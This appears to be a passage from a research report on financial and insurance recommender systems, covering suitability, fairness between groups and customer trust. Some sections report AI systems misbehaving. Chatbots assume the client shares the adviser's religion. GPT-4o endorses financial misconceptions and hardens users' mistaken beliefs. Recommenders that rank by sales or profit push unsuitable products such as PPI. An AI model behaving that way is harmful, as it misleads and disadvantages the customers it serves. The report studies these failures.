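In a better audit, experienced advisers label a sample of combinations as suitable or unsuitable without seeing the filter's decisions, and the auditors then count how many of the unsuitable ones the filter removed. They should also count the suitable ones it removed, because a filter can be too strict, like the rules in the textbook example that left cautious long-term savers with no products. Firms' filters are probably too loose more often than too strict, because every product removed is a possible lost sale, and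 a team judged by conversion has a reason to relax the filter.

### Payment protection insurance

The mis-selling of payment protection insurance (PPI) was the largest suitability failure in British retail finance, and it happened mostly without recommender systems. PPI was meant to cover a borrower's repayments after an accident, illness or job loss. Lenders sold as many as 64 million policies with loans, mortgages and credit cards, mostly between 1990 and 2010.

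Many buyers could never have made a full claim. Lenders sold cover against job loss to people who were retired, self-employed or already out of work, and cover against illness to people whose existing conditions the policy excluded. Some borrowers thought the insurance was compulsory, and others didn't know they had bought it. In 2007, insurers paid out only about 14% of premiums in claims. Firms have paid about £38 billion in redress since January 2011.

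A model trained on those sales could have learned to repeat them. Suppose a lender's sales staff sold PPI to 40% of retired borrowers and 40% of the rest. The model would learn that a retired borrower has a 40% chance of buying PPI. If only 10% of borrowers buy a credit card, a system that ranks products by chance of purchase would put PPI first for everyone, including retired people, who can't claim for job loss.

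Hit rate, profit and uplift would all have looked excellent for a recommender selling payment protection insurance (PPI). Uplift would have been high because few people would have sought PPI without being offered it. Among the usual measures, only those taken after the sale, such as refused claims, could have revealed poor suitability.

The lender could train the model on claims instead of sales, which would help, but slowly. Suppose 3% of employed buyers claim for job loss each year. Forty retired buyers with the same chance of claiming would make no claims in about 30% of years, so a year without claims would be weak evidence that the product didn't suit them. A lender with 40,000 retired buyers would expect 1,200 claims a year at that rate, so the absence of claims would quickly reveal the problem if someone checked.

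Another objection is that sales would fall once a model replaced the staff. Part of the 40% came from pressure and from borrowers who misunderstood what they were signing. If an app made a plain offer that was easy to refuse, fewer people would accept, and later versions of the model would rank PPI lower. This is plausible but depends on the screen design. If the insurance box were already ticked, or the "continue" button included the insurance, the old sales rate could persist.

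Software could arguably have prevented much of the harm from mis-sold payment protection insurance (PPI). A simple filter could remove job-loss cover for retired customers and would apply to every sale, whereas a salesperson with a monthly target may not ask whether the customer is retired. But the lender would have had to choose to use the filter, and in this example it would have lost 40 sales for every 100 retired borrowers. The financial regulator had overseen PPI sales since January 2005, yet mis-selling continued for years.

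The argument therefore holds for a model that learns only from sales, but not for one that filters customers by whether they can claim. It remains a thought experiment, but among the systems that researchers describe, it is fairly common to train on sales records with no record of whether the customer could claim.

### Too little insurance and too much

PPI is an example of over-insurance, paying for cover that the customer can't use or doesn't need. The opposite, under-insurance, is probably more common. Mills reports that 84% of British adults have some general insurance, such as car or home cover, but only 30% have a protection policy, such as life or income insurance. Only 28% of renters insure their belongings. These figures don't measure the gap exactly, because a single person with no dependants may not need life insurance.

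Capacity for loss is also useful in insurance, because people most need cover for losses they couldn't pay for themselves. A renter with £500 in savings, a £300 phone and other belongings worth £6,000 could replace the phone, but losing the rest in a fire would cost her 12 times her savings. A suitability rule would therefore put contents insurance first, whereas a model that predicts purchases might put phone insurance first if shops have been selling it successfully at the till.

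People can also be under-insured while holding the right type of policy. If a customer tells her insurer that her belongings are worth £3,000 when they are worth £6,000, many policies allow it to reduce a claim in proportion. After a burglary that costs her £2,000, she might get only £1,000. A recommender that records only "has contents insurance: yes" would treat her as fully covered.

Collaborative filtering can worsen both over-insurance and under-insurance, because it can easily recommend a sixth policy to a customer with five but has little data on a customer with none. Another risk is duplicate cover. Some bank accounts include travel insurance, and a customer who buys a separate policy usually can't claim twice for the same loss.

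Mills expects that a personal AI agent with a fuller view of someone's finances could spot missing cover and suggest it when their life changes. The same information would show which policies to cancel, but a company that earns money from sales has little reason to have its agent mention them. A firm can check whether its system considers unneeded cover as well as missing cover by counting how often it recommends buying nothing.

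## Fairness: who is shown which products

Suitability is judged one customer at a time, so a bank can recommend only suitable products and still show share funds mostly to men. Assessing fairness means comparing what different groups of customers get.

### Three tests that conflict

People who call a recommender fair may mean any of three things:

- Equal accuracy: the system predicts purchases equally well for each group.
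- Equal exposure: the system shows a useful product to the same share of each group.
- Equal outcomes: the groups end up equally well off, for example because the same share of each comes to hold a product that benefits them.

Suppose an app shows one product to each of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, either a share fund or a savings account, and the fund would benefit all of them. In the bank's past sales, 40% of men and 20% of women chose the fund, and the rest chose savings. A model trained on these sales shows the fund to 40% of men and 20% of women. The table compares its choices with what the customers bought:

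| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Bought the fund, model picked the fund | 300 | 100 |
| Bought the fund, model picked savings | 100 | 100 |
| Bought savings, model picked the fund | 100 | 100 |
| Bought savings, model picked savings | 500 | 700 |

The model is right about 800 customers in each group, so it is equally accurate for men and women. But it shows the fund to twice as many men as women, so exposure is unequal. Accuracy is also unequal if only missed buyers count as errors, because the model identifies 75% of the men who bought the fund but only 50% of the women who did.

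Accuracy and equal exposure would conflict even with a perfect model. It would show the fund to 40% of men and 20% of women, because those are the shares who bought it. With 1,000 people in each group, showing it to 300 men and 300 women would leave out at least 100 men who bought it and include at least 100 women who did not.

Equal outcomes can require something different again. Suppose half of the men who see the fund in the app open one, but only a quarter of the women do, and the app has room to show the fund 600 times:

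| Aim | Men shown the fund | Women shown the fund | Men who open one | Women who open one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match past sales | 400 | 200 | 200 | 50 |
| Equal exposure | 300 | 300 | 150 | 75 |
| Equal outcomes | 200 | 400 | 100 | 100 |

To get equal numbers of female and male fund holders, the app has to show the fund to twice as many women as men. The number of people who open a fund then falls from 250 to 200.

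### Real preferences or old exclusion

Past sales of 40% and 20% could have come about in two ways. Suppose the bank's advisers made all of those sales in conversation:

| | Advisers mentioned the fund to | Share of those who bought | Share of the group who bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different interest: men | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Different interest: women | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| Different offers: men | 80% | 50% | 40% |
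| Different offers: women | 40% | 50% | 20% |

If women hear about a fund as often as men but choose savings more often, perhaps because they need the money sooner or dislike the risk, there is a good case for basing recommendations on past sales. Showing the fund to more women would push aside a product they would rather have.

If advisers offered women and men different products, a model trained on the resulting sales copies that pattern, because it treats a fund that nobody mentioned to a woman as one she didn't want. A feedback loop can then maintain the gap even after those advisers have retired, as the model's recommendations influence the sales it is later trained on.

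The bank can't distinguish between these explanations using sales records alone, but it can if it also recorded who received an offer. If it didn't, it can show the fund to random samples of men and women and compare the share of each group who open one. If half of each group do, showing the fund to equal numbers of men and women also produces equal numbers of new fund holders, without reducing sales. The app gets 300 new fund holders whether it shows the fund to 400 men and 200 women or to 300 of each.

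A real difference in take-up between men and women doesn't show that it is fair to recommend them different products, because the bank's own terms may cause the difference. For example, more men than women may be able to meet a £5,000 minimum investment, which the bank could lower.

### How bias gets in

Recommendations can become unfair through proxies as well as through sales history. Proxies are facts that stand in for a trait the model never receives. Meta, which owns Facebook, deliberately uses them to check its own advertising. It estimates users' race from their surnames and postcodes, according to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025).

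Weak clues about a customer's ethnicity can quickly add up. Suppose an ethnic minority makes up 20% of a country's population, 40% of the people with a certain surname and 60% of the people in a certain postcode. The surname gives odds of 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 0.67, that a person belongs to the minority. The postcode multiplies those odds by 6, because its odds of 1.5 are six times the national odds of 0.25. The combined odds are 4 to 1, so someone with this surname in this postcode has an 80% chance of belonging to the minority. A recommender with hundreds of facts about each customer can pick up such a pattern without anyone intending it.

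Eligibility filters can create a gap in exposure between groups before ranking starts. Suppose a credit score threshold lets through 60% of one group and 30% of another, and the app shows a product to half of the eligible customers in each. Then 30% of the first group and 15% of the second see the product. A firm that measures exposure only among eligible customers will find 50% in both groups and report no gap.

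Profit margins can also differ between customers. Suppose a bank earns £120 a year on a credit card from a customer who carries debt, £30 from one who repays in full, and £70 from a savings account. The card is worth £84 on average in a district where 60% of cardholders carry debt, and £57 where 30% do. If customers are equally likely to take either product, a recommender system that ranks by expected profit will recommend credit cards in the first district and savings accounts in the second.

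### Why a missing offer is hard to notice

In the United States, a lender must notify applicants it rejects, and they can then ask why, complain or sue. People who never saw the loan offer get no notice and have no rejection to complain about.

Customers can learn little about whether an app treats men and women differently by comparing recommendations with a relative. If the app shows a fund to 40% of men and 20% of women, there is a 32% chance that a brother sees it and his sister doesn't. If it shows the fund to 30% of both, the chance is still 21%. The gap between 40% and 20% would be obvious among 200 customers of each sex, but only the firm can easily make that comparison.

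A firm may not have the data on race or sex it needs to compare which products different groups are shown. US lenders generally can't ask applicants about these traits outside mortgages, except to test themselves for discrimination. A lender can estimate the traits, as Meta does, but errors in the estimates make the gap between groups look smaller.

### Age, gender and income in the insurance study

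Bruun and colleagues ran one of the few fairness tests on real insurance purchases. They tested four models, including the demographic network, the nearest-neighbour model and one of their own recurrent networks, and compared each one's hit rate across age, gender and income groups.

The three models that use website visits were significantly more accurate for customers under 30 and significantly less accurate for those aged 60 and over. GRU4REC, which predicts the next click, was especially inaccurate for the older customers, though the data include many of them. The demographic network showed the same pattern to a lesser extent. The researchers suggest that older customers' visits are harder to learn from.

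None of the models performed significantly differently for men and women, although the data include more men. With roughly 5,400 test purchases, a gap of three percentage points or more would probably have shown up, so this is reasonable evidence against a large gap. Income had no strong effect, though the demographic network did slightly better for the lowest earners and the nearest-neighbour model slightly worse for people on middle incomes.

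At least for the test of equal accuracy, the paper's results on age contradict its conclusion that the team's models "are not biased against specific groups".

The demographic data are also a problem because they are area averages, which tend to hide gaps between groups. Suppose a model's hit rate is 0.85 for younger customers and 0.75 for older ones. Its hit rate is then 0.78 in an area where 70% of customers are older and 0.82 in an area where 30% are. The areas differ by 4 points, although the age groups differ by 10.

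Few whole areas have an average age under 30 or over 60, so the team may have had individual ages for this test, though the paper doesn't specify this. It also doesn't explain where the gender data came from, and gender is missing from its list of attributes.

The analysis covers only accuracy, not which policies the models recommended to each group, so a model could have recommended life insurance mainly to men without the analysis showing it. It also includes only people who went on to buy, which leaves out any group the insurer had failed to reach.

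### Who sees credit advertisements

Exposure is easier to study on social media because researchers can buy ads and see who gets them. In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues ran job ads on Facebook with identical targeting. In the most skewed cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male, and ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female. Facebook had agreed to stop advertisers from targeting credit, housing and job ads by age, gender or postcode, but the skew in this study came from Facebook's own choice of viewers.

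Facebook holds an auction each time it has space for an ad. It scores each ad as:

total value = bid × estimated chance that the user acts + ad quality

If a lender bids $10 per click and the quality scores are equal, its ad is worth $0.20 for a user with a 2% predicted chance of clicking and $0.10 for a user with a 1% chance. If a rival ad is worth $0.15 for both, only the first user sees the loan. A modest difference in past clicks can therefore determine whether a user sees an offer at all.

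In 2022 Meta settled a case over housing ads with the US Department of Justice. It agreed to build a system that adjusts bids until an ad's audience resembles the people who could have seen it. Meta later extended the system to job and credit ads, as Imana, Korolova and Heidemann note in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024). The system tracks a number called variance:

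variance = ½ × sum over groups of |expected share of showings − actual share|

If men and women should each get 50% of an ad's showings, but men get 40% and women get 60%, the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%), or 10%. The settlement requires a variance of 10% or less for most housing ads.

Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by running 36 pairs of identical ads, each with a $20 budget. They switched the correction on for one ad in each pair by labelling it as housing. The ads were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial service. Their audiences came from North Carolina voter records and had equal numbers of Black and white people and of men and women.

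Without Meta's correction, all 18 ads in the race tests, including the insurance and financial ones, differed from the expected racial split by more than 10%. With it, all 18 were within 10%. Gender variance was below 5% for 15 of 18 ads even without the correction. The researchers had to estimate the expected split by averaging the corrected ads, which makes those ads look accurate almost automatically. The correction did change delivery, but the test can't establish that Meta's target is right.

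The result for credit is less reassuring. The researchers ran the hair product ad, which Facebook tends to show to Black women, with different labels:

| Label | Share of showings to Black users |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Housing | 43–44% |
| Credit | 55–60% |

Meta's system corrected audience skew much less for ads labelled as credit than for ads labelled as housing. The settlement set no targets for credit, so Meta could apply a looser standard. The test used one ad for shampoo-type products on three audiences, so it shows how the system treats the credit label. Real loan ads may be less skewed before correction. Meta planned to add insurance and other financial products to the system from January 2025.

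### Religion in chatbots' financial emails

Khan, Umer and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Becomes Bias*, tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in May and June 2025. They asked each chatbot for a short email from a financial adviser to a client about global shares, life insurance or buying a house. The adviser and the client were each Christian, Muslim, Hindu or of no stated religion, which gives 16 pairings. Three researchers each ran every prompt, producing 432 emails.

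The researchers then looked for religious language, either explicit (such as "halal" or a quotation from scripture) or implied. Only 13% of Gemini's emails had none, compared with 15% of ChatGPT's and 18% of Grok's.

These figures overstate the problem, because the prompts for 15 of the 16 pairings mentioned a religion. A request to write to a Hindu client may reasonably imply that the religion matters. No email mentioned religion unless the prompt did.

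More worryingly, when prompts stated the adviser's religion but not the client's, the email drew on the adviser's faith in 21 of the 27 combinations of religion, topic and model, as if the client shared it. A bank could cause this by accident if it told its chatbot to speak as a particular adviser.

Life insurance emails were neutral least often, at 12.5% (about 18 of 144), compared with 18% (about 26 of 144) for emails about shares. The difference was statistically significant in only one of the six regressions, and only weakly. But the insurance emails used much less financial terminology, which fits the researchers' view that family protection prompts moral language.

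The study measured wording, not which product the chatbot recommended, though the two can overlap. Some emails suggested Sharia-compliant investments, which would help a Muslim client who wants them but narrow the choices of one who doesn't. Emails to Hindu and Muslim clients also tended to be more deferential ("you may wish to consider"), while those to Christian clients and clients of no stated religion were more direct ("you should"). If direct advice gets more people to act, the same recommendation could lead to different outcomes for these groups, but the study didn't test this because nobody received the emails.

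The content of advice can differ between groups too, as it did by gender in the simulations by Choukhmane and colleagues.

### What the law covers in December 2026

Most of the rules cover decisions about loans and policies, and few cover recommendations:

| Law | Decisions and prices | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Covers all lending, but the regulation now requires intent | Covers little beyond statements that put applicants off |
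| US Fair Housing Act | Covers home loans, including unintended effects | Covers housing advertisements |
| Colorado's AI law, from January 2027 | Covers lending and insurance decisions | Excludes them |
| Colorado's 2021 insurance law | Covers underwriting and pricing | Covers marketing |
| EU AI Act, high-risk list | Covers credit scoring, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance | Not on the list |

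The biggest recent change is in US lending, where the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed disparate impact claims from the regulation, effective 21 July 2026. These claims, which the regulation had recognised since 1977, challenge a neutral policy that disproportionately harms one group without a good enough reason, even if nobody intended the harm. A lender now breaks the regulation by using a proxy such as postcode only if it intends to favour or harm people because of a protected trait. A model that learns to use such a proxy by itself would be hard to challenge on that basis.

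The same rule makes it even harder to challenge a missing offer. The regulation generally protects only people who have applied for credit or received it. It also forbids statements that would make a reasonable person expect a refusal because of a protected trait, but under the new text, encouraging one group "cannot discourage" people who were not the intended recipients. A lender whose app shows a loan mainly to men has therefore probably not discouraged women in the legal sense.

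The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, is suing over the rule. The plaintiffs didn't ask the court to suspend it during the case, and the written arguments run into January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. The Supreme Court's 2015 decision allowing disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act still stands, so mortgage applicants have stronger protection than credit card applicants.

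Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI discrimination in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law requires firms to tell consumers when software materially influences a decision about lending or insurance, and to explain an adverse result within 30 days. Consumers can also ask for human review. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* (2026).

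The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* excludes advertising, marketing and "differentiated product recommendations". But if a bank uses a recommender's score to decide who may apply for a card, the score influences access to credit and may fall under the law. The state's detailed rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, May 2026).

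Colorado's older insurance law goes further, barring insurers from using outside consumer data, or algorithms built on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex and other traits. Its definition of insurance practices includes marketing, so an insurer that used purchased shopping data to choose whom to offer life insurance could fall under the law. The state's detailed rules began with life insurers in 2023 and expanded to car and health insurers in 2025.

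The EU AI Act would apply to a system that scores a customer's creditworthiness before recommending a loan, but not to one that only ranks funds or home insurance. Its high-risk duties, which include checking data for bias, were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Older EU equality laws already prohibit discrimination by race and sex in the supply of services, including neutral practices that put one group at a disadvantage without justification. These laws are a better way to challenge a recommender, if the customer can find out what it showed other people.

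### What the remedies cost

Removing variables from a model is the easiest remedy and often the weakest. In the insurance results, the models that used only website visits had no age data and still had the largest age gap, while the demographic network, which used age, had a smaller one. The best model also made almost 90 fewer hits in the test without the demographic data. If a firm deleted a variable such as sex from its records, it could no longer check for a gap on that variable.

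Re-ranking changes the order of products after the model has scored them. In the share fund example, moving 100 of the 600 places from men to women gives them equal exposure. If women are really half as likely as men to open a fund, 50 fewer men and 25 more women open one. If women are equally likely to open one, 50 more women do, and the bank loses nothing overall. In both cases, men who would have benefited from the fund miss out.

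An exposure floor avoids this by adding places for the fund. The bank could require that each group see the fund at least 80% as often as the group that sees it most. With men at 40%, women would have to reach 32%, so the app would show the fund to 120 more women, using places that would otherwise go to savings accounts. Between 30 and 60 of these women would open one, depending on how interested women are in the fund. The bank would also learn about that interest from how many of them take up the offer. The floor should count only customers the fund suits, or the app will push risky products at people who can't afford the losses.

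Meta's correction shows that a poor design can leave everyone worse off. In tests by Imana and colleagues, corrected ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and advertisers paid 12% more per person reached. In four of six detailed comparisons, both groups saw the ad less often. Splitting the $20 budget into four equal campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, reached more people in every group than Meta's system did. This approach requires knowing or estimating each person's race and sex, which most advertisers can't do but Meta already does.

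How a firm measures exposure matters as much as the size of the floor. Meta's settlement counts showings instead of people, so an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as balanced. The settlement also lets some ads miss the target. Using data on political ads, Imana and colleagues calculated that exempting the largest 19% of ads would leave 79% of showings uncorrected. A bank could make the same mistake by applying a floor to every product except its most popular loan.

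Floors carry a legal risk in US lending because they deliberately use sex or race. The CFPB's new rule stops for-profit lenders from using either to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes. A floor may well be lawful, because it changes who sees an offer, not who qualifies, and the rule allows encouragement aimed at one group. A cautious lender could get part of the benefit without data on race or sex by showing each loan to a small random sample of the customers who can afford it.

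## Trust: when customers follow recommendations and when they should

A recommendation affects customers only if they act on it. Trust is the customer's belief that the recommender is competent and honest, and reliance is following its recommendation. Reliance is warranted when the recommendation is good for that customer.

People can prefer an adviser without acting on its advice. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment that used real money, though it concerned charity rather than finance. Participants entered a £97 lottery and decided how much of the prize they would give away if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another person, and some didn't discuss it. Participants preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither kind of advice changed how they split the money.

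Firms often judge a recommender by its acceptance rate, which counts good and bad advice alike. Suppose two apps each make 80 good recommendations and 20 bad ones. Customers of the first app follow 64 of the good ones and 14 of the bad ones, and customers of the second follow 52 and 4. The first app has the higher acceptance rate, at 78% against 56%, but it leaves customers better off than the second only if following a bad recommendation loses them less than 1.2 times what following a good one gains them.

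### Weight on advice

When the advice is a number, researchers can measure how far someone follows it:

weight on advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advised − initial)

Suppose a customer plans to put 40% of her savings in shares. An app advises 70%, and she settles on 55%. She moved 15 of the 30 percentage points between her plan and the advice, so her weight on advice is 15 ÷ 30, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely.

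Whether a high weight is good depends on the right answer for her:

| Weight | Final share | Error if 65% is right | Error if 30% is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 25 points | 10 points |
| 0.5 | 55% | 10 points | 25 points |
| 1 | 70% | 5 points | 40 points |

Customers rarely know the right answer, but they may know whether their own estimates or the app's are usually closer. If a customer's plans and the app's advice both miss at random, with typical errors of s₁ and s₂, and the two errors are unrelated, the best weight to put on the advice is s₁² ÷ (s₁² + s₂²). If she is typically off by 20 points and the app by 10, the best weight is 0.8, which gives a typical error of 8.9 points. A weight of 0.5 gives 11.2, which is worse than the 10 she would get by adopting the advice outright. A weight of 0.5 is best only if she and the app are equally accurate. The formula fails if the app's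 errors tend in one direction, for example because it earns more from riskier funds.

### The Korean pension experiment

Choukhmane and colleagues assumed in their chatbot simulations that people follow advice exactly. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how closely people actually follow it in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* They recruited 400 employed South Koreans aged 35 to 55 whose workplace pensions let them choose their own investments. Each participant divided an imaginary pension balance among 11 products, using a table of past returns, risk grades and volatility. Participants then saw an AI recommendation and could revise their choice. A computer simulated each portfolio's growth until the participant turned 60, and the result determined a real bonus of 500 to 30,000 won (roughly $0.40 to $22).

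The experiment compared two AI recommendations that OpenAI models had produced from the same table. GPT-4 Turbo's recommendation was aggressive, putting 60% in the five riskiest products, and GPT-4o's was cautious, putting 20% in them. Participants knew that the advice came from an AI system but not which one. Half of them also saw a short paragraph explaining the advice. The experiment had no human adviser and no group without advice, so the results don't show whether people follow software more than they would follow a person.

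After seeing the advice, 81% of participants changed their portfolios, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation. With 11 products, the weight on advice becomes:

weight = sum of (actual change × suggested change) ÷ sum of (suggested change)²

Here is an example with three products:

| | Savings | Bonds | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Advice | 20% | 40% | 40% |
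| Final choice | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Suggested change | −40 | 0 | +40 |
| Actual change | −20 | −10 | +30 |

The weight is (800 + 0 + 1,200) ÷ (1,600 + 0 + 1,600), or about 0.63. This customer also sold bonds, which the advice didn't suggest. In the experiment, the average weight was 0.51 among participants who revised and 0.41 among all participants.

Because the software assigned the two recommendations at random, Choi and colleagues could also measure how much of the difference between them reached people's portfolios:

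| | Aggressive minus cautious recommendation | Resulting difference in final portfolios |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly return | +3.1 points | +1.2 points |
| Volatility | +6.3 points | +2.1 points |
| Share in the five riskiest products | +40 points | +13.7 points |
| Share in the two safest products | −20 points | −7.7 points |
| Sharpe ratio | −0.07 | No detectable difference |

People who received the aggressive advice could therefore expect to earn more, but only by taking more risk. Neither recommendation clearly improved the return per unit of risk. Sharpe ratios rose slightly on average after the advice, but the gain disappears if the correlation between the products' returns is 0.2 rather than 0, the value the team assumed.

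Participants in both groups followed the advice to about the same extent, although the advice differed between groups. Someone who needed a cautious pension had an even chance of getting the aggressive recommendation. Chance also affects the advice real customers get. Choi and colleagues asked each model the same question 100 times and used its most common answer, which came up only 32 times for GPT-4 Turbo and 16 times for GPT-4o.

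Overconfidence may explain some of the resistance. After the task, 27% of participants believed that their first portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the recommendation, and only 3% were right. Those who were wrong changed their portfolios as much as the others did, but moved only 14% of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26% for the others. Some may have formed this belief afterwards to justify their choice. But the finding fits *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), which reports that people who overrate their competence rely on AI less appropriately.

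### Correcting misconceptions

Advice can also change what customers believe, which may affect many later decisions. Ross, So and Lo (2026), in *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, tested whether a chatbot can correct common errors, such as the belief that past performance reliably predicts markets. American workers rated their agreement with ten misconceptions from −100 to 100, without knowing that the statements were wrong. Each explained why they held the misconception they agreed with most, discussed it with a version of GPT-4o whose instructions included finance professors' reasoning, and then rated their agreement with it again.

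In the first of three experiments, belief in the misconception fell by about 30 points more than belief in a neutral statement that participants had also discussed with a chatbot. The change lasted at least ten days among those who returned. On average, people ended up near zero, so the chatbot made them unsure of the misconception but didn't convince them it was false.

The second experiment varied what participants did between the two ratings:

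| Activity | Fall in belief, compared with the unrelated task | Share whose belief hardened |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated task | | 10.8% |
| Writing down their own reasons | None detectable | 19.6% |
| Chatbot told only to discuss the belief | None detectable | 27.6% |
| Chatbot told to correct the belief | 49 points | About 8% |

A chatbot may therefore do harm just by discussing a mistaken belief. One likely reason is that GPT-4o was unreliable on these questions. When the researchers asked it about each statement five times, its average answer agreed with several of the misconceptions.

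The third experiment varied the difficulty of the chatbot's arguments. Arguments that matched the participant's financial knowledge reduced belief by 54 points, and simpler ones by about 29 points less. Participants found the simpler arguments less convincing and the chatbot less competent. In the first experiment, people with less financial knowledge found the chatbot more credible and changed their minds more. They may also be the easiest to mislead, but none of the experiments had a chatbot argue for a misconception.

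The second experiment's main conclusion is weakened because only the correcting chatbot held a conversation of several turns, and the length of the conversation could explain part of its success. The team also excluded people from this group alone if they sent too few relevant messages. The group lost 24% of its participants, compared with 1% to 5% in the others, and those who stayed were probably more engaged. Ross and colleagues note that they measured stated beliefs, not financial behaviour, and tested only one model. Newer models may challenge errors more often without instructions.

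### Errors that customers see

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer human judgement even when an algorithm does better, especially after seeing the algorithm make a mistake. Some studies find the opposite tendency, called algorithm appreciation. According to *Knowing About Knowing*, people are less averse to algorithms if they can modify the advice.

Ben David, Resheff and Tron (2021), in *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors*, tested the effect of an adviser's mistake in an online game with small real payments. The 449 players each ran a lemonade stand and decided daily how many cups to make, given the price of lemons and a weather forecast. An adviser then suggested a number, which they could accept or ignore. On day 7 it recommended ten cups when there was no demand.

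| Game day | Situation | Players who took the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Advice becomes available | 60% |
| 7 | After four days of perfect advice | 85.5% |
| 8 | After the error | 61% |
| 10 | After two more days of accurate advice | 66% |
| 11 | A "Decide for me" button appears | 94% |

Some loss of confidence was reasonable. A player who began with no idea of the adviser's accuracy should expect it to be right about 83% of the time after four successes (5 ÷ 6), and about 71% of the time if the fifth recommendation then fails (5 ÷ 7). But without the advice, players had to guess from a weather forecast that was wrong one day in five, so most would have done better to keep following the advice.

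The jump on day 11 is more surprising, because players who had been rejecting advice they could see let the same adviser decide without seeing its number first. The stakes were a few dollars at most, so saving effort may have mattered more than money.

Players were no more averse to advice from an algorithm than to advice from a person. Those who thought a human expert was advising them took the advice 56% of the time at first, compared with 58% for those advised by an unexplained algorithm. By day 7, players took the algorithm's advice 16 percentage points more often than the human expert's, but after the error the two rates were about equal again. The players were online workers, who may be more comfortable with software than most bank customers.

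In investing, luck makes errors harder to recognise, so a customer who judges an adviser by one year's return may abandon the better one.

### Human and automated advisers

Experiments in *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) also found no general preference for a human adviser, either in people's trust or in how they invested, though participants rated the human as slightly more dependable. The money was imaginary, and the paper acknowledges that people might prefer a human for their own savings.

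*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 130 customers at two branches of a German savings bank decided whether to invest €100 in each of ten personal loans, before and after receiving advice. At least one in ten customers would be paid according to one of their decisions. One group received advice from an AI model and another from a banker who had used the model. A third group received the same advice as the second but was told only about the banker.

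The AI and the banker gave identical advice on four loans. Customers' final decisions matched that advice 79% of the time when a banker was involved and 68% when the AI worked alone. Across all ten loans, the gap was 15.5 percentage points after adjusting for other differences. It was 21 points for the riskier loans and not statistically significant for the rest. Customers who were told only about the banker followed the advice about as much as those who knew the banker had used AI.

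The banker's involvement didn't improve the advice, as the AI's advice and the banker's were each right for seven of the ten loans. In an earlier stage, 27 bankers had changed some of the AI's recommendations without significantly affecting the recommendations' accuracy. In an online follow-up with 87 people, a banker's involvement again increased reliance, even though both groups received the same advice and accuracy figure. The researchers attribute the effect mainly to emotional trust.

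Following the advice was profitable because it was usually right. Yang and colleagues estimate that customers with a banker involved earned about 45% more than those with AI alone. The estimate uses logarithms, which give extra weight to cases where someone lost nearly everything, so it probably doesn't mean 45% more euros. If the advice had usually been wrong, the same reassurance would have cost customers money.

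The study measures whether the final decision matched the advice, because weight on advice doesn't work well for yes-or-no choices. Weight on advice is also undefined when the advice matches the customer's first choice, because the formula then divides by zero. Even then, the advice may have persuaded a doubtful customer to keep that choice.

### Three explanations of the same recommendation

Suppose an insurer's app recommends contents insurance to a student who rents a flat. It could explain this in several ways:

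| Type | Explanation | What she can check |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-based | "You rent, your belongings are worth about £6,000 and you have £500 in savings." | Whether the facts about her are right |
| Similar-customer | "62% of our customers who rent and have car insurance also have contents insurance." | Almost nothing |
| Rule-based | "We suggest this to all renters who have no contents policy with us and whose belongings are worth more than their savings." | The facts, and whether the rule makes sense |

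The similar-customer version suits collaborative filtering most naturally, but all three could mislead her. If her parents' home insurance already covers her belongings, she doesn't need the policy, even if every statement in the table is true.

### Better decisions or more acceptance

Explanations can make people more likely to keep following an adviser after an error. In the lemonade game, the share of players who took the algorithm's advice fell by 41% after the error when the advice came with no explanation, by 16% when it came with a list of the kinds of data behind it, and by 21% when it came with a stated certainty of 90%. Players were also willing to pay about 77% more for advice with an explanation.

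The effect may not carry over to real investments. Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices*, ran a randomised trial on a French robo-adviser with 4,645 savings contracts. Half of the customers saw a chart of the typical traits of people with their recommended risk score, such as a long horizon or a high tolerance for risk. They accepted the recommended score 55.3% of the time, against 54.6% for customers without the chart. The trial includes only people who signed a contract, so it can't show whether the chart put anyone off signing.

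Of the customers who rejected their score, 79% chose a riskier portfolio. Many chose the riskiest, an all-share portfolio, and Boulu-Reshef and colleagues suggest that they had decided before they saw any advice. If the scores were sound, these customers needed a reason to accept less risk, and a chart of other people's characteristics was a poor one. In the pension experiment, the short paragraph of reasons also had no reliable effect on how far people followed the advice.

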